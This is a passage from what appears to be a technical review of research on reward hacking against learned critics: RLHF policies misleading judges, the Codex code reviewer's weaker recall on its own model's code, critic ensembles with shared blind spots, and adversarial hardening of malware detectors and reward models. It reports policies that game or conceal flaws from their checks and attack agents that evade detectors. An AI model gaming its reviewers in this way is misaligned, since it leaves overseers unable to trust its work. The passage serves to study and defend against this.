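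Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long text. Their paper had not mentioned the shortened inputs or the withheld passages, and many readers took the setup to be ordinary practice.

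In their critique, Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also found that the software in the programming experiment cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

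The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence about training in which the policy can find the answer and the critic can check it, but better evidence about training in which neither is possible. The mathematics experiment was also roughly a case of the second kind. Such cases are not rare. A critic that reads only part of a program often cannot check what the rest does, and the attacks in *ALIBI* exploited this.

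The programming result is still the best evidence here for concealment, but its reward came from simple tests rather than a learned critic, so it is only indirect evidence about critics. It supports the prediction that errors selected to pass one check can also pass another, because the policy had never encountered the tests that the judges wrote.

### A code reviewer in daily use

All of these experiments used small models. The most informative public figures on a large deployed system come from Trębacz and colleagues, who in December 2025 described the reviewer that OpenAI had built into Codex, its coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and it also checked every pull request inside OpenAI. The same underlying model wrote the code and reviewed it.

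The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on code written by people. The gap could mean that the reviewer raised more false alarms about Codex's code, or that people care less about improving code they did not write.

Trębacz and colleagues also measured the reviewer's recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a larger share of these problems in human code than in Codex's code. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code when they reduced how much it could reason.

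We would expect this result if Codex had adapted to its checks, but there are more ordinary explanations. Codex may have stopped making obvious mistakes, or the reviewer may overlook the same things as the writer because both are the same model. The test cannot separate these possibilities. It also leaves out any flaw that the earlier reviewer missed, which is the kind that training would probably favour.

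Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether a model learns to avoid its own checks. They instead looked at how often the reviewer raised useful issues in each kind of code. They concluded that the reviewer was still similarly effective, so oversight was not being meaningfully weakened. The figures are compatible with this conclusion but do not test it well, because a missed flaw produces no comment, and the share of comments that lead to changes is therefore little evidence of what the reviewer overlooks. They also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence because it does not depend on the reviewer's own verdict. However, they give no numbers for this and do not separate Codex's code from other code.

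OpenAI had also made strong adaptation less likely by keeping the checks that reward Codex during training separate from the reviewer that OpenAI ships. It did this partly because a policy that over-optimises for one critic could learn habits that make later review less effective. The separation is incomplete, since Codex and the reviewer share a model. In a talk about the system, Trębacz named two risks, code written to avoid the reviewer and developers who treat a clean review as proof that code is safe.

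The talk also included an example of how long it can take to establish ground truth. Trębacz had dismissed one of the reviewer's comments as wrong and discovered only after an hour of close study that it was right. OpenAI's figures are consistent with residue, where most of the remaining errors are ones the critic misses, but they cannot show whether missed flaws have become more common or better hidden. To find out, experts would have to examine random samples of approved code from successive versions of Codex, without using the reviewer's comments as a guide.

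## Using several critics at once

OpenAI keeps a separate critic for later review. A developer can also combine several critics, called an *ensemble*, in the training reward. If the critics miss different flaws, the policy can no longer earn full reward by exploiting just one of them. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines the scores and on how many flaws every critic misses.

### Ways to combine scores

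The simplest rule is to average the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two more cautious rules. For *k* critics with scores *r*₁, …, *r*_k, the three rewards are

average: (*r*₁ + … + *r*_k)/*k*

lowest score: min(*r*₁, …, *r*_k)

average with a penalty for disagreement: (*r*₁ + … + *r*_k)/*k* − *λ* · variance

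The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If critics only accept or reject, taking the lowest score means rejecting an output when any critic rejects it, which is stricter than a majority vote.

The table applies these rules to three invented patches, with *λ* at 0.5.

| Patch | Three critics' scores | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
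|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flawed, one critic overrates it | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Flawed, all critics overrate it | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the critics' scores are averaged, one badly mistaken critic is enough to put a flawed patch above the correct one. The two cautious rules prevent this, but no rule helps when all three critics make the same mistake.

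The critics' scores also have to share a scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers is better, so its zero point is arbitrary, and taking the lowest score from several such models may be meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

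### How shared misses limit the gain

Suppose two critics each miss a share *m* of all flaws, and the developer rejects any output that either critic rejects. A flaw then gets through only if both critics miss it, which happens with probability

*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each critic misses 20% of flaws and the misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), both miss 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second critic removes four fifths of the first one's misses in one case and only two fifths in the other.

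Rejecting work whenever any critic objects also produces more false alarms. Four independent critics that each flag 10% of sound work will together flag 34% of it (1 − 0.9⁴), so a policy trained on their verdicts would get no reward for about a third of its sound outputs. A majority vote is a compromise, with three independent critics at these error rates missing about 10% of flaws and flagging about 3% of sound work.

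With three or more critics, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how many flaws all the critics miss. Suppose three critics each miss 20% of flaws, and any two of them both miss 12%. All three could then miss as few as 4% of flaws or as many as 12%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not, in general, determine how often all models fail together, and measures the discrepancy on models that answer questions. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% expected from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the excess was larger than chance would explain.

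For averaged scores, correlation limits how many independent critics an ensemble is worth. If *J* critics have equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their mean is as accurate as that of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

independent critics. This can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand critics are worth fewer than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and its answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared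 with 71.8% for the best single model.

People disagreed on some of these items, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of answers correct, while the best single model got 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

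### Why training makes shared misses more important

These figures describe critics judging work that nobody has optimised against them, but training changes the mixture of flaws. Suppose a policy starts with 60% correct patches and 40% flawed ones, and a patch scores 1 only if every critic accepts it. Under strong pressure, the reweighting formula removes all the rejected patches and leaves this mixture:

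| Critics, each missing 20% of flaws | Flawed patches after training |
|---|---|
| One | 11.8% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 7.4% |
| Two, independent | 2.6% |

The second critic is worth having in both cases. But a flaw that only one critic missed earned no reward, so training removed it. Both critics therefore miss every flaw left in the final policy's work, and their agreement is no evidence that a patch is correct.

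Averaging critics' scores also helps less when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that picking the best of *K* outputs inflates the winner's score by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *v* is the variance of the critics' average error. The proof assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution and that the critics have no constant bias. If each critic's error has a variance of 1 and *K* is 32, the limit is 2.6 for one critic and 1.3 for four critics with independent errors. If the four critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.1, and adding more such critics could only lower it to about 1.9.

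Disagreement between critics cannot reveal the part of the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if an output were better than it seems by some amount, and every critic underrated it by that amount, the scores would be the same. No analysis of the scores alone can therefore tell the two situations apart. As a result, a penalty for disagreement discourages outputs that fool only some critics but does not discourage outputs that fool all of them.

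Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that training on one critic can quickly weaken others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Other models then judged its wrong answers from before and after training.

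| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's starting model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The table comes from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three, the strict ensemble's acceptance of wrong answers rose to 65%.

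Before training, 44% of the wrong answers got past all three judges in the ensemble, and after training 55% did. If the judges had made independent mistakes at the rates shown, the figures would have been 24% and 47%. Shared misses therefore account for about 20 percentage points before training but only about 8 after it. Most of the later figure comes from the judges' individual miss rates, which all rose when the model was trained against one of them. A low correlation between judges after training is therefore no evidence that an ensemble is working.

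Training on the strict ensemble's verdict did not help, and it shifted a held-out judge's verdicts even more. Zhou tested this under unfavourable conditions, using an answer format that suppressed the policy's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. When the policy could reason and got about 84% of its answers right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points.

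### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' setup, which used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the ensemble.

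When the best answer was chosen from up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality eventually declined when the ensemble averaged its scores, but not when it used the lowest score or penalized disagreement. In reinforcement learning, the latter two methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

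Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

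Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members differed in pretraining. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model preferred the summaries selected by such an ensemble to the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. Quality was also least likely to fall during reinforcement learning when the ensemble's members differed in pretraining.

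Ensembles did not prevent every failure. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the preferred answers in the human data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for general quality, and stopped including numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes. For example, human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models learned that preference from the same ratings and extended it far beyond what the ratings showed.

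*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, and derives how quickly it falls as the ensemble grows. Averaging can remove errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that every run produces.

Newer experiments mostly support Eisenstein and colleagues. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Averaging their scores led to a correct pick 10.0% of the time. The other rules ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and none was clearly different from averaging. Using five models instead of one raised the rate by about 3 percentage points. The answers came from a tiny model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed small differences, but it doesn't support the idea that a cleverer rule can make up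 for shared errors.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a policy on school mathematics, using a language model's estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with known answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the policy filled its solutions with empty assurances that they were right. Using four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. This happened even though the reward averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' estimates, so one confident rejection lowered the reward sharply.

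Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse and helped more than three additional evaluations did.

### Attacks aimed at the whole ensemble

Security researchers found the same limit before anyone trained language models this way. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three combinations of defences against inputs altered to fool a neural network. Two used components designed to complement each other, and the third combined independent defences. An attacker who adapted to the complete system defeated all three with small changes to the inputs. *ATHENA* (2020) argued in response that two or three defences are too few, and proposed a vote among many classifiers, each trained on differently transformed inputs.

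*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) develops its attack against a weighted vote of several malware classifiers. It cites earlier evidence that ensembles resist attacks better than single models. But the votes are combined into one score, so an attacker can search for programs that lower it, just as with a single classifier. Nasr and colleagues similarly attacked many substitute models at once.

An ensemble is more likely to work if its members resist different kinds of attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that no single defence withstood both changes to a file's features and changes to the program itself. It proposes training a separate detector for each and flagging any file that either one flags, so an attacker would have to evade both. The proposal is untested and would raise the false-positive rate.

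Rejecting anything that even one critic flags might help. In Anderson and colleagues' tests with edited malware, a median of 26 out of 65 antivirus engines still flagged a file after the edits. A majority vote would therefore have accepted the typical edited file, while a rule that let any engine reject it would have blocked it. With 65 engines, though, such a rule would also block a lot of harmless software. Critics that read each other's arguments also don't count as separate checks. In VulTrial, misleading comments fooled the debating agents every time.

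### Which differences between critics help

Choosing critics from different companies is the easiest way to make them differ, but the benefit can be small. In Chen's tests on a mixture of subjects, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. A developer has to measure shared errors on labelled examples, because models' names don't reliably predict them.

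Critics can also share false alarms. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Strict judges from several developers doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve such answers in a model's training set. On questions it had not seen in training, the model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five equally strict judges barely helped. The two models tested this way refused 85% and 95%.

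The judges' misses overlapped less. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so a second judge would have caught many of them. The policy had learned these errors question by question, and on new questions the difference was only 3 points. This is some of the best evidence for using several critics, though the answers were only a few words long, which gave the policy little room to develop a persuasive style.

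Giving critics different information may matter more than choosing different models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions. One model checked each answer against a list of criteria and supplied the reward. Three stronger models from different companies checked the same criteria but were not used in training. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger critic than GPT-4o-mini, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

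The weak critic made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. For example, both gave credit for answers that met only part of a criterion or implied something they should have stated. Even with the strong critic, judges using the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges working without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The criteria largely failed to penalise those flaws, so a larger panel of critics using the same criteria would have missed them too.

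Zhou's most effective change was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had not achieved this, because it tended to reproduce the answer it had been shown. The separate analysis that protected VulnLLM-R from misleading comments worked in a similar way. Zhou's method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, which it could do about 93% of the time here. It also suits mathematics better than code, since two correct patches may look quite different.

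### Models that review their own family's code

Zhou's results suggest that models are poor reviewers of work from their own family. After training, the larger Qwen judges accepted 20 to 25 percentage points more of the Qwen policy's wrong answers than before, compared with increases of 9 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma. But Gemma was lenient from the start and ended up accepting the most wrong answers, so a strict judge from the same family can be better than a lenient one from another.

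In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), code models trained repeatedly on programs they had written. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs and trained on 5,000 of them. Song and colleagues compared using no filter to select the programs, using fixed checks such as whether the code compiled, and using the model's own judgment of its code.

Every version ended up worse than the starting model. The fixed checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but they did not test whether a program did what the task required. The model's own judgment sometimes filtered programs well early on, then stopped filtering them. In the clearest case, the model approved more of its own programs while fewer of them were correct. Song and colleagues explain this with the same kind of reweighting formula, in which selecting by a reviewer's score has the same effect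 as no review once nearly all of the model's programs get the same score.

The main experiments used a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the reviewer changed along with the writer, so the decline may not carry over to a strong, fixed reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer is much more capable, but it too shares a model with the agent whose code it reviews, and it has lower recall on that agent's code. If the flaws in the code were identified independently, adding a reviewer from another model family would help show how much of the lower recall comes from shared blind spots.

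## Adversarial training of the critic

An ensemble cannot catch a flaw that every member misses. Developers can also try to make each critic miss fewer flaws. In adversarial training, they search for examples that fool the critic, label them correctly and train the critic on them.

### The worst allowed change

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the critic to lower its average error on a fixed set of examples. In adversarial training, the developer first looks for the change to each example that most increases the critic's error, then adjusts the critic to lower that larger error. In symbols, the objective is

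min over *φ* of E[ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*_φ(*x*′), *y*) ]

where *x* is an example, *y* is its correct label and Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed versions of *x*. The critic is *f*_φ, with adjustable parameters *φ*. The loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is, and E is the average over the training data.

Suppose a flawed function has three equivalent versions, and the critic assigns a 0.9 probability of a flaw to the original and 0.7 and 0.1 to the two rewrites. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so the losses are 0.11, 0.36 and 2.30. Ordinary training on the original changes the critic little because the loss there is already small. Adversarial training uses the largest loss, 2.30, so it trains the critic on the version it misses. If the largest loss falls below 0.69, the critic gives every version more than a 50% chance of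 being flawed, and nobody can hide the flaw by choosing among the three.

The guarantee covers only the versions in Δ(*x*). The critic may still miss a fourth version outside that set, perhaps one with a misleading comment. The guarantee also depends on finding the worst version. A program usually has too many allowed versions to check them all, so developers use an attack to search for bad ones. The critic then learns to resist what that attack finds. For example, adversarial training of Gmail's file router helped only against attacks no larger than those used in training.

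Semantics-preserving changes are convenient for adversarially training a critic because they don't change the correct label. When a policy in training writes a new patch, someone has to determine the correct label for it.

### Hardening malware detectors

*REPLICANT*, from August 2026, used reinforcement learning both to attack Android malware detectors and to harden them. Its agent disguises malicious apps by adding pieces of code from legitimate ones. At each step, it either adds another piece or submits the app to the detector. It practises on a substitute detector trained on separate data. Against the real target, it gets 20 submissions per app and sees only the verdicts.

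The researchers used seven detectors, three ways of turning an app into features and two training periods. This gave 42 possible targets and 42 possible substitutes, or 1,764 pairs. The evasion rate averaged 78.8% across all pairs. Adversarial Program Generation (APG), an earlier attack that picks the most effective additions for each app separately, reached 65.2% under the same conditions, and random additions reached 59.4%. When the substitute was the same type of detector as the target, the rates were 96.6%, 77.7% and 62.6%, respectively.

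Here training added 19 percentage points on average and 34 in the easiest case, much more than in Anderson and colleagues' 2018 experiment, where a trained agent beat random edits by at most three points. The absolute rates are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers calculated how each addition would change an app's features and did not rebuild and run every app.

The agent's skill also transferred to new detectors better than the apps it had already disguised did. Apps disguised against a substitute detector evaded the target detector only 43.3% of the time. When the agent could keep adjusting the app, the evasion rate reached 78.8%, and it passed 43.3% within about three submissions. A policy that has learned to score well with one critic may likewise need little further training to score well with another.

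To harden a detector, the researchers trained a new agent against it, this time with access to the detector's confidence scores. They labelled every evading app the agent produced during training as malicious, added these apps to the detector's training data, and retrained the detector. They did this for 15 rounds, doubling the agent's training every five rounds because evasion became harder. For comparison, they hardened a second set of detectors in the same way with apps from APG. They then attacked both sets with both methods, again with full access to the detectors.

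| Detectors hardened on | Evasion rate, REPLICANT attack | Evasion rate, APG attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT apps | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG apps | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening detectors on REPLICANT, the stronger attack, brought average evasion below 17% for both attacks, including APG, which the detectors had not been trained on. Hardening on APG left detectors about six times as exposed to REPLICANT. Testing a detector on the attack it was hardened against can therefore be very misleading. After hardening on APG, a random forest detector let through 7.8% of APG's apps but 77.4% of REPLICANT's.

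The researchers attribute the difference to variety. APG tends to reuse the same few additions, while a learning agent tries many combinations on its way to a good strategy, and all the successful ones go into the detector's training data. The averages also hide some failures, such as one detector that was hardened on REPLICANT apps but still missed 51.2% of APG's.

These results apply when the attacker can make only the changes that the defender trained on. To test an attacker with new changes, the researchers hardened detectors using half of the available code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half evaded them 8.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the attacker the remaining pieces in steps, and the evasion rate rose to 91.3% with the full set. For detectors hardened on APG, the rates were 49.5% and 96.1%. Better adversarial training therefore lowered evasion by about 41 percentage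 points against familiar changes, but by only about 5 against the full set. The type of attack stayed the same throughout, since the new pieces also came from legitimate apps and the agent added them in the same way.

Hardening also lowered the detectors' average F1 score on ordinary apps, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month after training. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some detectors to 18 points for one. Over three years, all the detectors got worse as apps changed, but the hardened ones had a slightly higher average score, 29.5 compared with 26.7. Training on disguised apps may have prepared them for some of the variety in later malware.

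Updating a detector on ordinary data can undo the protection from adversarial training. Adversarially trained detectors let through 0.1% of apps over the three years against agents that no longer learned. When the researchers updated the detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, accuracy on ordinary apps improved greatly, but evasion rose to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept evasion at 0.6% without reducing accuracy. A developer who retrains a critic on new, ordinary outputs may therefore have to repeat the adversarial training.

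### Vulnerability detectors and unfamiliar changes

In an earlier study, *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) found a similar limit in vulnerability detectors. They tested six fine-tuned code models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, after applying semantics-preserving changes to the test functions, such as reordering a function's parameters or inserting code that never runs. They then repeated the test with detectors trained on functions changed in the same way, and with detectors trained on functions changed in a different way.

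The table shows how many points the average score fell compared with unchanged test functions. The scores are accuracy for the first collection of functions and F1 for the second.

| Training functions | CodeXGLUE | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same change as in the test | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| A different change | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same change restored roughly two thirds of the lost performance, while training on a different change made the loss somewhat worse. The detectors seem to have learned to ignore one particular rewrite, or to use new accidental features it introduced, without learning that rewrites in general are irrelevant.

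Variety helped here as well. The detectors recovered part of the loss when each training function received a random change from the set, excluding the one used in the test. Some changes were closely related, such as different ways of adding comments, so the tested change was often not completely new.

The average losses are small because Risse and Böhme applied each change once and did not search for versions that would get past the detector. Without that search, this was also a weak form of adversarial training. Renaming a function or its parameters lowered scores by about one point or less, so renaming is not a serious weakness in every detector. The most damaging changes lowered individual detectors' scores by more than ten points.

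Risse and Böhme also tested whether the detectors could tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Detectors with ordinary training were right 43% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. This matters more for a policy than for an attacker, because a policy gets no extra reward for repairing a flaw if the detector gives the same verdict before and after. Adversarial training on disguises does not address this problem, because it teaches the critic to ignore irrelevant differences rather than to recognize the ones that matter.

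Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions raised detectors' accuracy on new pairs to 60%. But these detectors classified only 56% of ordinary test functions correctly, compared with 66% for detectors trained in the usual way. Wrong labels may explain part of the difficulty. Risse and Böhme examined 100 functions that the dataset labelled vulnerable and could confirm a vulnerability in only 68; they found none in 23.

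### When the labels are wrong

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how much adversarial training depends on correct labels. They used five existing attack programs to build two collections of disguised Windows malware, with 44,347 and 33,596 files. They then trained classifiers on ordinary files mixed with disguised ones, which made up 0.1% to 20% of the training data.

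When trained without disguised files, the classifiers missed 26.1% of the disguised test files in the first collection and 72.9% in the second. Adding correctly labelled disguised files to the training data reduced both figures. The disguised files used for training and testing came from the same attack programs, so this tested resistance to familiar changes. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the disguised files still worked.

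Wrong labels had the opposite effect. In the first collection, adding disguised files labelled as harmless, at 0.5% of the training data, raised the share of disguised files that the classifier missed from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

Košťál and Jureček used wrong labels to imitate a realistic mistake. A developer who cannot label new files by hand may let another classifier do it, and some disguised files will fool that classifier too. On the first collection, the training did more harm than good when 20% of the disguised files had wrong labels, but not when 10% did. On the second, even 20% was tolerable. The same risk arises if a developer trains one critic on a policy's outputs using labels from a second critic, because the training reinforces any blind spot the two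 critics share.

### Bugs that people inserted

Creating a flaw deliberately is one way to be sure it is labeled correctly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes code reviews.

Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They could run an existing critic on the altered code, and were supposed to keep trying subtler bugs until the critic missed one in at least one of three attempts. The rule was not strict, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. In terms of the min-max objective, the programmers did the searching, and the allowed changes were any bugs they could think of.

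The same programmers then ranked several reviews of the altered code. They knew what the bug was, so they could easily tell which reviews had found it. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings and trained CriticGPT on the reward model's scores. They twice updated the critic that the programmers had to beat.

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than experienced programmers who spent about 50 minutes on each review, and people preferred its reviews to the programmers' more than 80% of the time. A critic trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs.

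The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, the errors ChatGPT had made by itself. According to the paper's abstract, people preferred model-written reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the same work, instead gives 63% as how often people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to ChatGPT's. Either way, people had already caught all of these natural bugs, so the test could not show how well CriticGPT finds errors that people miss.

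A second test came closer. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its review agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When people re-rated answers from the flawless group without a review, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased in CriticGPT's favour, since the 24% covers only the answers it flagged.

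CriticGPT also reported nonexistent problems more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of them than CriticGPT did alone.

McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make naturally. This is the limit of Δ(*x*) again, because the critic learned to find the bugs that people thought of inserting. They suggest training models to insert more natural bugs. They never trained a policy against CriticGPT. Testing this directly would have cost too much, so they assumed that helping people catch more bugs would lead to better training data and better policies. The work shows that adversarial examples can raise a critic's recall, but provides no evidence on whether the higher recall lasts when a policy is optimised against the critic.

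In June 2024, OpenAI was beginning to use models like CriticGPT in collecting human ratings. CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code and could not look through a repository. The nearest thing to a successor is the Codex reviewer, which handles whole pull requests. Trębacz, who co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, described it with colleagues.

### Reward models trained on their own failures

Reward models provide the most direct evidence on how adversarial training affects a policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to find answers that a reward model overrates. They needed a way to recognise bad answers without asking people, so they used a second reward model. If *R*₁ is the score from the model under attack and *R*₂ the score from the second model, the attacker's reward is

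*R*₁ − *λ* · *R*₂

as long as *R*₁ is above the average score of the starting policy's answers. Otherwise the attacker gets a large penalty. The weight *λ* was between 8 and 12, so the attacker earned most by finding answers that the first model liked and the second strongly disliked.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. People who compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones judged the attacker's worse in 79–100% of cases. For an ordinary policy trained three times as long as was useful, the figure was only 18–24%. Many of that policy's answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. A dedicated attack can therefore find much worse errors than ordinary training does over a similar number of steps.

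To harden a reward model, researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with good ordinary answers, labelled the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new model on the enlarged data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more examples made the resulting policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on human preference data, using either an ordinary or a hardened reward model. Quality peaked after about 80 training steps with the ordinary model, while policies trained with the hardened one kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In a separate experiment that measured quality with a large "gold" reward model, the hardened model raised the peak only slightly. Adversarial training thus mostly delayed the point where quality stopped rising with the score, and did less to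 raise the best quality a policy could reach.

The delay is still valuable, because developers often cannot tell exactly when quality peaks. The delay would have been hard to predict from RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, on which the hardened model scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 83.3. The whole process of training the hardened model took 672 hours of computing on one type of graphics chip, compared with 224 hours for the usual process.

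Like an ensemble, the method misses errors that its reward models share. If both models overrate the same bad answer, the attacker gets little reward for producing it, and the answer never enters the training data. In the experiments, disagreement between the reward models was a good way to find extreme failures but a poor guide to small differences in quality. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 on the attacker's answers and only −0.05 on ordinary answers.

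### Reward models and unfamiliar changes

The limits reported in *REPLICANT* and by Risse and Böhme also apply to reward models. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained models against several types of text change and tested each model on the other types. Training against small edits often gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa, though protection carried over better in reward models than in search engines' ranking models.

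The best results came from combining four types of adversarial training. In most of the tests, the attacker had up to 512 steps to edit an answer that people had rejected so that the reward model scored it above the preferred answer. In the test with inserted sentences, an attack succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised an answer's score.

| Attack on the reward model | Success before hardening | Success after hardening |
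|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word changes guided by the model's internal calculations | 95.3% | 64.7% |
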